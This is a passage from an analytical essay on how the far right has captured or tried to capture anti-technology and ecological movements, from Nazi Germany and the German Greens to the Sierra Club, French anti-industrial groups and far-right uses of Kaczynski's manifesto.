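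Employment shows the same priorities. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon, 2026) uses a secret official survey to show that the aircraft industry grew from 8,357 workers in mid-1933 to 126,656 at the end of 1937. The industry gained almost 120,000 workers while the farms were losing 400,000. By Chambon's rough estimate, military spending explains about a third of the fall in unemployment between 1932 and 1936. This effect on jobs gave the regime another reason to favour factories.

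During the war, the SS forced 60,000 prisoners from the Dora camp to dig tunnels for a rocket factory in the Harz mountains. About 20,000 of them died in under two years. German nationalists had taught people to revere mountains and forests, but the regime used them to shelter an assembly line.

### How nationalists made peace with machines

The Nazis kept talking about soil and soul while they embraced modern technology. *Reactionary modernism* (Herf, 1984) explains how they could do both. German nationalists had long contrasted *Kultur*, the nation's own inner life, with *Zivilisation*, the shallow commercial modernity they saw in the West, and machines seemed to belong to *Zivilisation*. The people Herf calls reactionary modernists made technology part of *Kultur* by presenting it as an expression of German will and creativity, while still rejecting liberalism, commerce and Enlightenment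 reason.

The writer Ernst Jünger did this most vividly. He volunteered in 1914 hoping for adventure, and learned that courage was little use against a machine gun. In *Storm of Steel* (1920) and later books, he presented the war as a forge that had made its survivors hard and precise enough to live with machines and even find them beautiful. *The Worker* (1932) extended this idea to a whole society organised for production and battle.

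Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, brought a simpler version to the public. Opening the Berlin motor show in 1939, he conceded the old conservative worry that modern technology might make people soulless, but claimed that National Socialism had solved the problem by filling technology with soul. He called the result "steely romanticism".

Engineers had their own reasons to listen to the Nazis. They resented having less prestige than lawyers, and many thought that profit-seeking held technology back. In a 1930 party pamphlet, the engineer Peter Schwerber blamed Jewish finance for holding technology back and claimed that National Socialism would set it free. Earlier antisemites had instead blamed Jews for the factories.

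The engineers' associations then lost their independence much as the artisans' guilds had. The Association of German Engineers, which had about 30,000 members, offered its services to the new regime in 1933, hoping to survive. By 1937 Todt had cut the number of engineering associations from eighty to sixteen and put them under a central office, and in 1939 he became chairman of the Association of German Engineers. In January 1933 about 7,000 of Germany's 300,000 engineers had belonged to the Nazi party, roughly the same proportion as in the population. The regime didn't serve their profession especially well. Enrolment at the technical universities fell from 17,745 in 1933 to 12,287 in 1939, although the association thought the country needed thousands more engineers.

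The main criticism of Herf is that he set out to explain something that was never puzzling. Rohkrämer (1999), in *Antimodernism, Reactionary Modernism and National Socialism*, argues that nationalists who liked machines seem paradoxical only if one assumes that technology and the Enlightenment belong together. Many authoritarian governments have modernised their countries. Most of the German right had accepted technology before 1914. The largest farmers' lobby wanted an "agrarian and industrial state", and hikers in the youth movement visited factories on their trips.

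Rohkrämer also distinguishes the Nazis from Jünger. Jünger believed that people must adapt to technology, and that a nation must reorganise itself to do so. The Nazis thought anyone with enough willpower could control technology, and they combined it with folk costumes, cosy houses and light entertainment. Their press reviewed Jünger's *The Worker* rather critically.

Rohkrämer seems right that there was no paradox, though Herf's evidence about what propagandists and engineers wrote still largely holds. The criticism also affects what the Nazi case can show about capture, because if most of the right had accepted machines decades earlier, the Nazis disappointed a minority of allies who had hoped for something else when they rearmed, but did not abandon an anti-technology programme of their own.

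### Italy's Futurists

Enthusiasm for machines drew some of the first supporters to Italian fascism. The poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded the Futurist movement in 1909 with a manifesto that glorified war and declared a racing car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue. In 1919, he attended the Milan meeting where Mussolini founded the fascist movement, and that autumn he ran for parliament on its list.

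Marinetti left the Fascists in 1920, partly because Mussolini was reconciling with the monarchy and the church, and Marinetti wanted to get rid of both. He later returned and accepted a seat in the regime's academy. Futurism never became the official style, and in 1929 Mussolini signed a treaty with the Pope. The Futurists got the aeroplanes and wars they wanted, but had to give up much of the rest of their programme. The far right can evidently capture movements that embrace technology too.

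### Japan's wartime industry

In Japan, the officers and officials who gained influence after Tachibana's failed uprising admired economic planning and tested it in Manchuria, which Japan had occupied in 1931. A five-year plan for heavy industry began there in 1937. In 1938 a mobilisation law gave Japan's government power over labour, materials and prices in the domestic economy.

Agrarians did benefit from Japan's empire. In 1936 the government adopted a plan to settle a million farming households in Manchuria, and some agrarian teachers trained young settlers for it. The settlers often received land that the authorities had taken from Chinese farmers. At home, wartime rice controls increased payments to tenant farmers and weakened their landlords. But the state helped these farmers in order to feed and defend an industrial economy at war, and it never tried to replace industry with village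 farming.

### Today's pro-AI right

Part of today's hard right is as enthusiastic about machines as Marinetti was. In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, Durand Folco (2026) argues that two ideologies hold together the coalition behind Donald Trump's second administration. One is paleoconservatism, which favours traditional values, tariffs and staying out of foreign wars. The other is what he calls neoreactionary accelerationism. Unlike militant accelerationists, its followers want technology and capitalism to develop faster. Its main writers are the British philosopher Nick Land and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who thinks a chief executive should run the state like a company.

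The investor Marc Andreessen made the link to Futurism explicit by invoking Marinetti in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. Durand Folco also cites the administration's deregulation of the digital industry and its launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. He describes his work as interpretation and criticism not based on fieldwork, so it is better evidence of what these writers believe than of how many people in government or industry agree with them.

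"Technofascism", his name for this alliance, is disputed. The journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, who wrote a 2025 book on the subject, use the term too. But in an interview, *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), they say that common enemies, rather than common principles, unite the coalition's factions, and Hadjadji thinks the ideology partly serves to hide business interests. Jean-Louis Missika, one of their interviewers, went further and argued that Andreessen and his fellow investor Peter Thiel are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that most technology bosses joined Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt to a Democratic victory. Tesquet replied that this is why Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusts them.

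Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, objects to the label "technofascism" for different reasons. He thinks it treats technology as a neutral tool that fascists happened to pick up, and that critics apply it to so many things that it no longer identifies any of them. He proposes "vectofascism" to describe how algorithms give each person a different stream of information instead of gathering a crowd. His objection to vague use is fair, but the new word seems unlikely to be clearer.

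"Fascism" also fits part of this ideology poorly. Fascists wanted a stronger nation-state. Yarvin's proposal is undemocratic too, but it would break nations up into a "patchwork" of small territories that companies would run and that would compete for residents. A safer claim is that some influential people on the hard right strongly favour AI, while conservatives in the United States remain divided over AI policy.

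### How far the pattern holds

In both Germany and Japan, the far right's anti-industrial allies lost whenever their aims conflicted with preparation for war. Capture tended to mean that the anti-technology aim was dropped while the nationalism survived. But these are only two cases, and they aren't independent, since both governments were arming in the same decade and ended up as allies in the same war. The German conservationists and Darré had also never asked for an end to industry, so neither case shows what would happen to a movement that did. Italy isn't a third case, because the Futurists favored machines.

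Governments can turn against urban industry. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge, who were communists, emptied Cambodia's cities and forced the population into the fields, and a horrifying number of people died. Even the Khmer Rouge planned to export rice to pay for machinery.

The most likely reason for the German and Japanese outcomes is that a state preparing for war needs steel, engines and fuel. That would apply to almost any government in an arms race, whatever its politics, and probably applies especially to the far right, since many of its politicians already treat AI as a race between countries. A far-right government might well keep its promise to restrict a technology if it saw no military or economic use for it, but AI is unlikely to be such a technology.

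## Attempts to take over organisations, and how some were defeated

The Nazis could replace the artisans' elected guild leaders because they controlled the state. A far-right group without state power has to win control of an organisation under the organisation's own rules, or hope that the existing leaders adopt far-right views. A rule that prevents one may not prevent the other.

### How outsiders or leaders gain control

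The success of entryism depends mostly on numbers. Outsiders join, pay the subscription, nominate candidates and vote together. They only need to outnumber the members who vote, who are usually a small minority. If 1,000 of a group's 10,000 members vote, just over 1,000 newcomers could beat them all, and a few dozen could decide the result if the regular voters were evenly divided.

Several rules make a takeover harder. A waiting period stops people from voting as soon as they join. Staggered terms force entryists to win several elections in a row, and a ban on belonging to a rival organisation makes them choose between the two. A group can also require a large majority to change its purposes. The simplest defence is for ordinary members to turn up and vote.

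These defences do little against leadership drift, because no outsider has to join. A founder or editor who is already in charge adopts new ideas, makes new friends and changes the newspaper to match. Members can stop this only if they can remove the leader or if several people share control. Otherwise they have to leave, and they may lose the name and the mailing list.

### The right-wing founders of the German Greens

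People on the right were among the first to campaign against nuclear power in West Germany, so they did not have to infiltrate the movement. Günther Schwab, an Austrian novelist and former Nazi, founded the World League for the Protection of Life in 1958, and it was campaigning against nuclear power well before most of the left took an interest. Werner Haverbeck, who had run a Nazi organisation for folk culture and the homeland in 1933, led its German section from 1974.

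The movement then outgrew people like Haverbeck. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and by the late 1970s local initiatives across the country were putting up candidates. Three older men with right-wing pasts helped to bring these lists together into a national party:

- Herbert Gruhl sat in parliament for the Christian Democrats and had written a bestseller on the limits of growth. He left his party in 1978 and founded Green Action Future.
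- Baldur Springmann, an organic farmer from Schleswig-Holstein, had belonged to Nazi organisations in his youth.
- August Haussleiter had helped to found Bavaria's conservative party after the war, then led a nationalist splinter group. By the 1970s his small party had moved towards pacifism and ecology.

In June 1979 their joint list with the left-wing pacifist Petra Kelly won 3.2% in the European election. The result brought in several million marks of public money, which made the group worth controlling.

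About a thousand delegates founded the Greens as a federal party in Karlsruhe on 12 and 13 January 1980. The main fight was over entryism from the left. Gruhl's conservatives wanted to keep out members of West Germany's small communist parties, and the congress agreed in principle to ban membership of another party, while leaving the state branches some room for exceptions. The ban did not do what the conservatives wanted, because a faction of the Communist League had already broken away to work in the Greens. One of the faction's members, Rainer Trampert, became a federal speaker of the party in 1982.

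The conservatives lost on policy two months later, in March 1980, when delegates in Saarbrücken adopted a programme that went far beyond ecology, with demands for disarmament and a 35-hour week. The delegates chose Kelly, Haussleiter and Norbert Mann as the party's three speakers and passed over Gruhl. At the next congress, in Dortmund in June, Haussleiter resigned as speaker after journalists reported on his past. By early 1981 Gruhl and Springmann had left the party.

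In 1980 Gruhl was a conservative who disliked growth and communists. He left because he kept losing votes; nobody expelled him, although people often tell this as the story of a party throwing out its fascists. Haussleiter gave up his post but remained a Green, and in 1986 he won a seat for the party in the Bavarian parliament. His politics had changed, and a rule that banned anyone with a nationalist past would have excluded a useful founder.

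Gruhl's later career suggests that the delegates had nevertheless avoided some far-right influence. He became the first chairman of the Ecological Democratic Party, a conservative green party that he and his allies set up after leaving. In 1989 that party passed a resolution separating itself from parties of the far right. Gruhl resigned as chairman and soon left the party, and in his last book, published in 1992, he warned against the mixing of peoples. The World League's German section went further to the right. Its president in the 1980s was Haverbeck's wife Ursula, whom courts later convicted repeatedly of denying the Holocaust.

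The Greens did face far-right entryism a few years later, in West Berlin. Most people who would have been Greens there belonged to the Alternative List, which left the party's official Berlin branch tiny. The branch was a likely target because it had few members to outvote and a valuable name. Right-wing extremists moved into it, and in 1985 the federal party cut ties with the branch and worked with the Alternative List instead.

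### Two votes at the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation with hundreds of thousands of members, has the best records of an attempted takeover, because its members vote by post and the ballots are counted. The club is neither militant nor opposed to technology.

The quarrel was about immigration. Some members argued that more people meant more damage to American land, and that a conservation group therefore had to support lower immigration. In 1996 the board declared the club neutral on the issue. Members who disagreed collected enough signatures to force a vote, and the board added its own proposal to stay neutral to the same ballot. In April 1998 the board's proposal won by about 60% to 40%, or roughly 47,000 votes to 31,000.

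Only about one member in seven had voted. The gap was about 16,000 votes and anyone could join the organisation by paying a subscription, so another attempt must have looked worthwhile.

The dissidents next tried to win control of the board. Members elected five of its fifteen directors each year. In 2003 Paul Watson, a director who had founded the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd, told an animal-rights conference that he and his allies held a third of the board and were three seats short of control. He mainly wanted to end the club's tolerance of hunting, though he also favoured less immigration. In 2004 three supporters of lower immigration stood for election: Richard Lamm, a former Democratic governor of Colorado; Frank Morris, who had directed the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation; and David Pimentel, an ecologist at Cornell.

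None of the three was a white nationalist, but anti-immigration websites, some of them white-nationalist, urged readers to join the club in time to vote. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, warned of a hostile takeover. Its co-founder Morris Dees stood for the board purely to publicise the warning, and asked people not to vote for him. The club's leaders sent the ballots out with a notice about outside interference. Lamm, Morris and Pimentel sued, arguing that the leadership was biasing the election, then dropped the case.

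They had a point about the tilt. But the publicity raised turnout. In April 2004 about 172,000 members voted, nearly 23% of the total and more than twice as many as in 1998. All three dissident candidates lost by several votes to one. The dissidents forced another ballot on immigration policy in 2005 and lost that too, by about five to one.

Turnout defeated the attempt, and staggered terms helped by giving the club's old guard a year's notice. Money may have mattered too. David Gelbaum, an investor who gave the club more than $100 million, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2004 that he had warned its director in the 1990s that it would never get another dollar from him if it came out against immigration. The warning suggests that donors had influence as well as members, though it doesn't explain how 172,000 people voted. A donor with the opposite opinion could have pushed the club the other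 way.

### Earth First! splits

A handful of American conservationists started Earth First! in 1980. It had no members, board or ballots, and anyone could adopt its name. Its activists blockaded logging roads, disabled bulldozers and hammered spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw. These tactics made it militant, unlike the Greens and the Sierra Club, though it opposed the destruction of wilderness more than technology in general.

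Dave Foreman, the best-known founder of Earth First!, put wilderness ahead of people, sometimes brutally. In a mid-1980s interview, he said the best response to famine in Ethiopia was to let nature find its own balance. A pseudonymous writer in the movement's journal welcomed AIDS as a check on population. The novelist Edward Abbey, whose stories of sabotage had inspired the group, wanted to close the border with Mexico. Extinction Rebellion's *Résistantes 2025* (2025), notes from a workshop on ecofascism, cites Abbey as an American example of someone who tied nature to national identity.

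Murray Bookchin, an anarchist who thought ecological problems had social causes, attacked all this in 1987 as misanthropy with racist implications. Foreman later said he regretted the remark about Ethiopia. By then a younger and more left-wing group had formed within Earth First!, especially in northern California, where Judi Bari wanted loggers as allies against the timber companies. In April 1990 she and others there renounced tree-spiking, which could maim a sawmill worker. A month later a bomb exploded in her car and badly injured her.

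Foreman resigned that summer, complaining that the group had become too much a part of the left. The journal's editors went as well, and a new collective took over.

The followers changed while the founder's views did not, which is the reverse of leadership drift. The movement had no constitution, so the side with more active people kept the name. Foreman did not move to the far right. He worked on plans for large nature reserves, sat on the board of the Sierra Club for a time in the 1990s and campaigned for lower immigration. But the movement had no way to decide whether his opinions were also its own. Nothing in its structure would have kept out the newcomers of the late 1980s if they had been nationalists instead of socialists and anarchists.

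### Richard Hunt leaves Green Anarchist

Richard Hunt, who helped to start the British paper *Green Anarchist* in 1984, is the clearest case of a critic of industry who ended up among the far right. He believed that cities and states live by taxing the countryside, and he wanted people to return to small, self-sufficient villages. His belief was close to the one Tachibana held in Japan, and at first it was no more fascist than Tachibana's.

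Hunt broke with his fellow editors over the Gulf War of 1991, when he wrote in support of British forces and they objected. He left and founded *Alternative Green*. Its contacts came to include Troy Southgate, a former National Front activist who led a tiny group called the National Revolutionary Faction and promoted "national anarchism", the idea that self-governing villages could each keep to their own race. In 2000 Hunt's and Southgate's circles planned an "Anarchist Heretics Fair" in Brighton, but called it off when anarchists and anti-fascists threatened to protest. Southgate has also published a defence of entryism, which makes his intentions clear.

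The far right gained Hunt and a small magazine, but not the original paper, because his co-editors could refuse him. If Hunt had owned the paper alone, he would have taken it with him.

*Green Anarchist* broke with Hunt over his patriotic politics, but it later praised the methods of a mass murderer from the far right. In 1998 one of its remaining editors, Steve Booth, wrote that the Oklahoma City bombers had had the right idea. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people there in 1995, came from the American far right.

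### The French dispute

France's current argument over critics of technology is about texts and friendships, and there is no vote to settle it. The accused belong to what the French call the anti-industrial current, which began on the radical left. *De l’Encyclopédie des Nuisances à la pensée anti-industrielle*, a thesis from the University of Bordeaux, traces it to a circle of revolutionary writers in the early 1980s. Amorós (2014), in *Qu’est-ce que l’anti-industrialisme et que veut-il ?*, says it emerged partly from the failure of the old independent workers' movement.

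Critics have concentrated on two groups. Pièces et main d'œuvre ("parts and labour") is a small collective in Grenoble that has written against nanotechnology and genetic engineering for more than twenty years. Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), founded in 2022, takes much of its thinking from Kaczynski's books and wants to bring down the whole technological system. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Anti-Tech Resistance*, the group is known only for legal activism. The entry lists a blockade of a cybersecurity conference in Rennes in November 2024 and a counter-summit on AI in Paris in February 2025.

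The dispute started over assisted reproduction, which Pièces et main d'œuvre regards as a form of eugenics. In 2014 the group serialised a book against it, which many on the left took as an attack on lesbian couples and single women. In 2019 Tomjo, a Lille writer close to the group, described on its site the accusations he had faced locally since the debates over the book.

A second quarrel was about Covid. In October 2022 a programme on a Paris radio station accused the writer Matthieu Amiech of "Covid denial" and criticised his collective, Écran total, for its position on the pandemic. Amiech (2023) answered on the same station the following January.

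An anonymous pamphlet then gathered the charges under the title "Le naufrage réactionnaire du mouvement anti-industriel" ("The reactionary shipwreck of the anti-industrial movement"). In *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?*, Collectif Ruptures, a small group that draws on anti-industrial ideas, lists the labels it and others had received: reactionary, "proto-fascist", Covid-denying and indulgent towards the far right.

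At the end of 2024, the federal council of France's Green party voted unanimously for a motion, *EELV's Connaître, identifier et combattre les écologies identitaires et réactionnaires (2024)*, that rules out any cooperation with the far right, including on environmental campaigns. The motion describes both ecologists who slide towards ethnic or reactionary ideas and a far right that appropriates ecology. It lists theories of overpopulation, some conspiracy talk, survivalism and "certain techno-critical currents" among the warning signs. It doesn't name the currents, which makes the warning hard to apply fairly.

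### The Lille statement and the reply

By 2025 ATR had become the main target. That October the environmental site Vert accused the anti-technology group itself, in a headline, of covering its tracks to infiltrate the green movement.

In the title of a statement published on 16 December, six organisations in Lille asked whether ATR is half fascist and half reactionary. The signatories were the local branches of Extinction Rebellion and Les Soulèvements de la Terre (known for occupying and sabotaging construction sites), two anti-fascist groups, the political group L'Offensive, and the technology workers' collective OnEstLaTech. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Lille : l'« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, a furious reply by Tomjo and a co-author signing as Mitou, quotes the statement at length.

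The signatories made several kinds of accusation:

- ATR claims to be neither left nor right and ignores class, feminism, racism and disability.
- It treats nature as something with a fixed essence, and would rather reduce the population than share wealth.
- Behind its radicalism are "transphobia, ableism and eugenics".
- It inherits the ideas of Pièces et main d'œuvre, which the signatories call "antiqueer, Islamophobic and sexist".

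They wrote that ecology's "repressed fascism" was taking shape, "so no pity", and that ATR was not welcome at their events. They said they wanted instead to take over machines and use automation so that people could work less. Republican newspapers had told French machine-breakers much the same in 1848.

Tomjo and Mitou answered in February 2026 that the statement offered no proof. They pointed out that the far right is, and mostly has been, much keener on technology than on ecology. They read "no pity" as a threat. They noted that a founder of L'Offensive runs a software cooperative whose product large corporations use, and concluded that engineers were defending their class. They also recalled that Georges Marchais, the leader of the French Communists, called ecologists reactionaries in the 1970s.

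Ruptures is calmer and concedes more. It agrees that campaigners should avoid all links with the far right's intellectuals, but it refuses to treat ideas as contagious and condemn people for quoting someone who once quoted the wrong person. Its members met while protesting against France's Covid pass in 2021. They admit that conspiracy theories and far-right talk circulated there, but say they went anyway, with leaflets setting out egalitarian views, because most of the left had stayed away.

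### Ties, doctrine and disagreement

These accusations need different kinds of evidence. Evidence of a tie to the far right would be a link like Hunt's with Southgate, a joint event or shared magazine, or members moving into a nationalist party. Neither the Lille statement, as Tomjo and Mitou quote it, nor the Greens' motion gives such an example for ATR or Pièces et main d'œuvre. The pamphlet does seem to have raised a connection with at least one conservative philosopher, because Ruptures names him when it agrees that people should keep their distance. That deserves an answer from whoever had the connection, but it is far from evidence of capture by the far right.

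The French New Right's ecological doctrine assigns each people to its territory, and according to La Vie des idées (2021) it has spread through the rest of the far right over thirty years. Tomjo and Mitou instead blame engineers and managers, and describe ecology as a universalist movement that does not care about anyone's origin. Another text from Pièces et main d'œuvre calls Elon Musk a fascist and an antisemite, and likens him to Henry Ford. The local Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR) group's press release on the Rennes blockade appeals to people who care about nature, democracy and freedom. Groups can hide their views, but a movement that hoped to win over nationalists would presumably give them something to like.

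Most of the remaining charges reflect disagreement, which is not evidence of far-right ties. Someone can oppose IVF, or think feminism is a distraction from the fight against machines, and still want equal citizenship for everyone. Those opinions may be wrong, and a trans activist has good reason to stay away from people who hold them. The charge of Islamophobia is different, because hostility to Muslims as a group would come close to the far right's central idea. That charge is unresolved, because the signatories gave no example in the passages that Tomjo and Mitou quote, and Tomjo and Mitou dismissed it without answering it.

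The reply also has weaknesses. Tomjo and Mitou define fascism as a style of government built around efficiency and hostile to parliaments, and treat the persecution of minorities as indefensible but secondary. To support this they claim that Fascist Italy never repressed homosexuality, but its police sent hundreds of men into internal exile for it. They also say no ecologist ever proposed forced sterilisation, a few lines after praising Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* for opening a debate. In that book Ehrlich regretted that the United States had not helped India to sterilise fathers of three or more children. This doesn't make Tomjo and Mitou fascists, but it suggests that they would be slow to notice a nationalist who talked about population in a tone they found acceptable.

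The Extinction Rebellion notes argue against ATR that its rejection of other causes opens the way to an authoritarian ecology, but add that the writer Pierre Madelin prefers to speak of "confusionism", a blurring of left and right that leaves people unsure what they are supporting. That term fits the evidence better than "fascist". ATR says it must stay non-partisan to concentrate on the technological system, and a group with that position has no obvious reason to turn away a nationalist who shares its view of technology.

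Other French critics of technology reject this choice. Terrestres (2025) published a text by festival organisers who refuse smartphones, oppose nuclear power and call themselves feminists. They complain that people keep presenting feminism and criticism of technology as enemies. The sociologist Irénée Régnauld has published a book that he describes as an internal critique of the current. Two historians, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), replied in October with *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?*, which goes back to the current's foundations.

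### Why some organisations held

| Organisation | Who could join | Who decided | Programme | Readiness to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Greens | Individuals, with a leaky ban on belonging to another party | Elected delegates | Broad | Conservatives left after losing votes; the party cut off its Berlin branch in 1985 |
| Sierra Club | Anyone who paid | All members, by post | Conservation, neutral on immigration | Low; the leadership campaigned against its challengers |
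| Earth First! | Anyone who used the name | Whoever was active; editors ran the journal | Wilderness, with social causes added later | No procedure; the founder resigned |
| *Green Anarchist* | No membership, only readers | A few editors | Anarchism and the end of industry | Co-editors broke with Hunt |
| Anti-Tech Resistance | Recruits to local groups | A central leadership, by Tomjo and Mitou's account | The end of the technological system | Unclear |

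Membership rules did surprisingly little to prevent takeovers, and voting did much more. The Sierra Club survived even though anyone who paid could join, while the Greens' ban on dual membership failed against the people it was aimed at. In both organisations, a large body of ordinary members chose between the two sides, and most did not want what the right was offering. If they had wanted it, the right could have taken over both organisations legally under the same rules.

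A broad programme helped the Greens, because conservatives who accepted closing reactors could not accept disarmament and the 35-hour week, and they left without expulsion proceedings. But breadth can't be essential, since the Sierra Club won by keeping its programme narrow and staying neutral on immigration. Both organisations had decided, openly and in advance, how to treat the subject their challengers cared about most. ATR has decided to leave such subjects alone, which is not quite the same as having a position on them. Kaczynski's advice on whom to admit, which was mainly to keep leftists out, would not provide one.

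The defences that worked best are the ones a militant group is least able to use. A network that breaks the law can't publish a membership list, hold a postal ballot or advertise its congress. Earth First! and *Green Anarchist* depended on whoever was active in them at the time, and in both cases those people happened to be on the left. The cases here probably also overstate how often defenders succeed, since a failed takeover of a famous organisation leaves vote counts and newspaper stories, while a three-person magazine that drifts to the right may leave hardly any trace.

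## How the far right adopted Kaczynski

When Richard Hunt moved towards the far right, his co-editors at *Green Anarchist* could stop him from taking the paper with him. An author can't protect a published text in the same way. Anyone can reprint only the parts they like, change a few words and make the author a symbol of their cause. He can protest, but he can't expel them because they don't belong to a group he runs.

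Theodore Kaczynski is a good test of how far such capture can go, because he wrote about machines rather than race and lived long enough to object to it. A former mathematician living in a cabin in Montana, he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He died in prison in 2023. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, describes ecofascists wishing "Uncle Ted" a happy 80th birthday. One hoped he would live to 88, because the number is neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler".

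### What Kaczynski argued

In September 1995 two American newspapers published Kaczynski's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), a manifesto of 35,000 words, after he threatened to kill again if they refused. Sean Fleming, a political theorist, reduced it to five claims, which UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) reproduces:

1. Modern technology is a single system that perpetuates itself and that nobody controls.
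2. Human biology and psychology are badly suited to life in that system.
3. If the system keeps developing, it will destroy humanity or subjugate it completely.
4. Nobody can reform the system, so only a revolution can prevent the catastrophe.
5. Left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from technology.

The second claim depends on what Kaczynski called the "power process". He thought people need goals that take effort, and need to reach a reasonable number of them. A hunter who has to find food meets this need every day. In his view, industrial society makes survival easy, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, research or political campaigning, which never quite satisfy them. He called some people "oversocialized", meaning that they have absorbed society's rules so deeply that trying to think and feel morally becomes a burden.

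In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) used the papers the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin and his later letters to trace the sources of these ideas. Kaczynski drew his criticism of technology mainly from Jacques Ellul, who did not blame technology on any group. He took the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and apparently took oversocialization from the biologist René Dubos. Only "wild nature", his term for whatever is free of human control, came from an environmentalist source.

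The historian Peter Staudenmaier instead places Kaczynski near the German right-wing critics of civilisation, including Ludwig Klages. Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read Klages or the others, and Staudenmaier concedes that he is describing a resemblance rather than an influence. The archive shows that Fleming is right about where Kaczynski's ideas came from. But the resemblance still helps to explain who liked them, since readers rarely check where an idea came from.

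Kaczynski disagreed outright with the far right on race and nation. He mocked Americans who panicked about Japan overtaking them and called nationalism "a great promoter of technology". He also treated overpopulation, a favourite subject of ecofascists, as a mere symptom of the industrial system and told revolutionaries to have as many children as they could.

Kaczynski's main rule was that revolutionaries must have no goal except destroying the system. He argued that if they also wanted social justice, they would need central organisation to enforce it, and that would need fast transport and communications, so they would end up keeping most of the technology they had set out to destroy. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants a white state, which would need an army and the factories to supply it. Germany and Japan in the 1930s fit this part of his argument fairly well.

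### Green anarchists and the Mexican bombers

Kaczynski's first sympathetic readers were on the left. He had called himself an anarchist in his letters to newspapers, mostly because he felt he needed a label and no other seemed to fit. Green anarchists, who oppose civilisation as well as the state, believed him. John Zerzan, one of their best-known writers, became his confidant, although he objected that mail bombs could easily kill children or mail carriers.

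These readers took up Kaczynski's hostility to technology and his admiration for life in small groups. They left out his contempt for campaigns against racism and sexism, which they saw as part of the same struggle. The disagreement eventually ended Kaczynski's friendship with Zerzan. In 2001 Kaczynski told Zerzan to leave technology to "the people who are serious about it" if he thought such issues mattered more. Zerzan replied that single-issue politics always needs criticising.

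Others had objected sooner. In 1996 the editors of *Green Anarchist* called Kaczynski's theory of revolution "unpleasantly elitist". The same year, Fulano's essay *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, written for the anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*, rejected the "single, overriding goal" because opponents of technology have many connected aims. Kaczynski came to agree that he and the anarchists didn't belong together, and in 2012 he described calling himself an anarchist as "a big, big mistake".

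The American right, meanwhile, was using Kaczynski to discredit environmentalists. After the left blamed Republicans for the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, conservative commentators responded by blaming environmentalists for the Unabomber. One compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore, then the vice president. Fleming thinks much of Kaczynski's reputation as an "ecoterrorist" dates from this quarrel.

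The Mexican eco-extremist group Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS) began as Kaczynski's most direct imitator. According to Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger*, it started sending bombs to scientists in April 2011, and that August one injured two scientists at the Monterrey Institute for Technology and Higher Education. Its early statements praised Kaczynski, Zerzan, anarchism and revolution.

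*There's Nothing Anarchist about Eco-Fascism* (Campbell 2017) reports that ITS had disowned all of these within a few years. The group continued its bombings and its devotion to wild nature, but dropped the idea that anyone would be freer afterwards. In May 2017 it claimed to have killed two hikers and a young woman, Lesvy Rivera, and justified the killings by saying that every human deserves extinction.

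Campbell, an anarchist writer, doubted that ITS had committed any of the killings. The group's statement gave no details of them, and the only picture in it came from Facebook. A court later convicted Rivera's boyfriend of murdering her. Since ITS claimed a murder that someone else committed, it is a poor source on its own importance, and counts of its attacks that rely on its statements are probably too high.

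Campbell understandably calls ITS fascist, but the far right puts one people above the others, while ITS wants all of humanity gone. The group shows that an anti-technology current can leave the left and turn on it without being captured by the far right.

### From Breivik to Buffalo

In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist, killed 77 people in Oslo and on the island of Utøya. He had copied parts of his manifesto from Kaczynski's. Christ (2021) notes in *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber* that he replaced words such as "leftism" with words such as "multiculturalism". Breivik wanted to use Kaczynski's mockery of the left against his own enemies, but he was not interested in the rest of the argument, which was directed at the industrial system.

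Ecofascist groups online took more from Kaczynski. Their subculture appeared on Twitter and the messaging service Telegram around 2017, and in 2018 Golden Dawn, a Greek neo-Nazi party, translated his manifesto. Molloy (2022), in *Understanding Eco-Fascism*, studied 15 public Telegram channels over three months and found four main themes: Kaczynski's opposition to technology, hatred of cities, a cult of ancestral manliness, and pagan folklore tying white people to the land. Kaczynski united the channels more than anything else. The posts seldom attacked particular ethnic groups, though they presented white people as the natural inhabitants of their landscapes.

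Ecofascists borrowed some of Kaczynski's doctrine as well as his image. They shared his wish to see industrial society fall, and they admired his life in the cabin and his bombings. But they expected a racial hierarchy to return after the collapse, because they thought nature itself was fascist. Fleming identifies a deeper difference in their views of technology. An ecofascist could come to accept it if his own nation controlled it and could use it against other populations, but Kaczynski objected to the technological system whoever ran it.

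ICCT found that neo-Nazis on Telegram channels that celebrate terrorism venerated a "holy trinity" of Kaczynski, Breivik and Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber. The founder of the Pine Tree Party, a small American ecofascist movement, put a large collection of Kaczynski's writings and prison letters on its website and sold clothes printed with "Kaczynski Electric".

Posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, show that the influence could run in either direction. Christ quotes a user who thought that if Kaczynski's goals "would bear fruit, Jewry would be finished one way or another". This user saw the end of technology as a means to an antisemitic goal. But in a document that circulated on the same board, the writer tried to persuade racists to put technology first, arguing that the things they hated, such as diversity, were "dwarfed when compared to industrial society". That is closer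 to an anti-technology movement recruiting from the far right.

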